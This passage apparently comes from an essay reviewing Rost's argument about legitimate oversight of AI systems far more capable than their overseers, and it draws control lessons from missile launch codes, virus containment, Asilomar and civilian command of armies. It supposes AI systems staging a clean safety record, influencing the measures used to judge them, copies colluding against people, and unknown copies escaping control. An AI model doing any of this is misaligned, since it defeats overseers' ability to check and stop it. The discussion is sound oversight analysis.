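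One objection is that the argument is circular. Rost takes his tests from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand and challenge their rulers, so a ruler whom nobody can understand is bound to fail. He replies that existing institutions had mixed results on the tests, so he has not chosen them to guarantee failure, and that the failures show which parts of the theory depend on that assumption. This is a fair answer, but a related problem remains. Rost calls the gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work, so the failure of those checks follows largely from the definition. The argument does not address the factual question of whether any particular system will be that far ahead of its overseers.

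Rost raises two further doubts about his own argument. If people find the system's reasoning obscure only because they lack tools to read it, better tools could solve the problem of legitimacy. The problem would remain only if no human could follow the reasoning even with full access. He also considers only a single system, but several systems with different goals might check one another. That would help to the extent that they did not cooperate against people, as copies of one model might.

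People could also judge the system by its results, as patients judge a surgeon. Rost takes this possibility seriously, but notes that a system far more capable than its judges could influence the measures they use. The case for judging by results is stronger for a confined system with a narrow job, because its overseers can restrict it to questions whose answers they know how to check. A system that governs people could rarely work under that restriction.

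### Which lessons survive

Checking that a barrier works is as necessary for AI as for missiles, and probably more so, because an agent that finds a shared password may use it within minutes, while a Minuteman missile could not exploit its own launch code of eight zeros. McNamara could have learned about the zeros by asking any launch crew. Someone who neither installed the barrier nor reports to its operators should do the checking.

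Keeping copies of a virus in few places reduces the number of laboratories where an accident can happen. The same precaution also applies to AI systems that can plan, where it has the added benefit of preserving the developer's ability to stop every copy. That ability is of little use once an unknown copy is running elsewhere.

The Asilomar method of starting with strict limits and relaxing them as the evidence allows is sensible for AI too, but the evidence has to be something the system could not have staged. Tests on models that lack the dangerous knowledge would qualify, and so might reliable methods of examining a model's internal workings. A long record without incident, which would be enough for a bacterium, would not be enough for an AI system, because the system could have staged it.

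Armies offer the most encouraging precedent, because civilians have kept authority over soldiers who can plan and who know more about war than civilians do. They did this by dividing power among people of similar ability, some of whom would refuse to join a plot and could explain to the civilians what was going on. A developer could try to copy this by using human experts together with either several AI systems of different origins or weaker systems that it has better reason to trust. That seems workable while the strongest system is only somewhat ahead of the rest. If it were as far ahead as Rost imagines, nobody could explain to the overseer what was going on, as other generals did for Truman.
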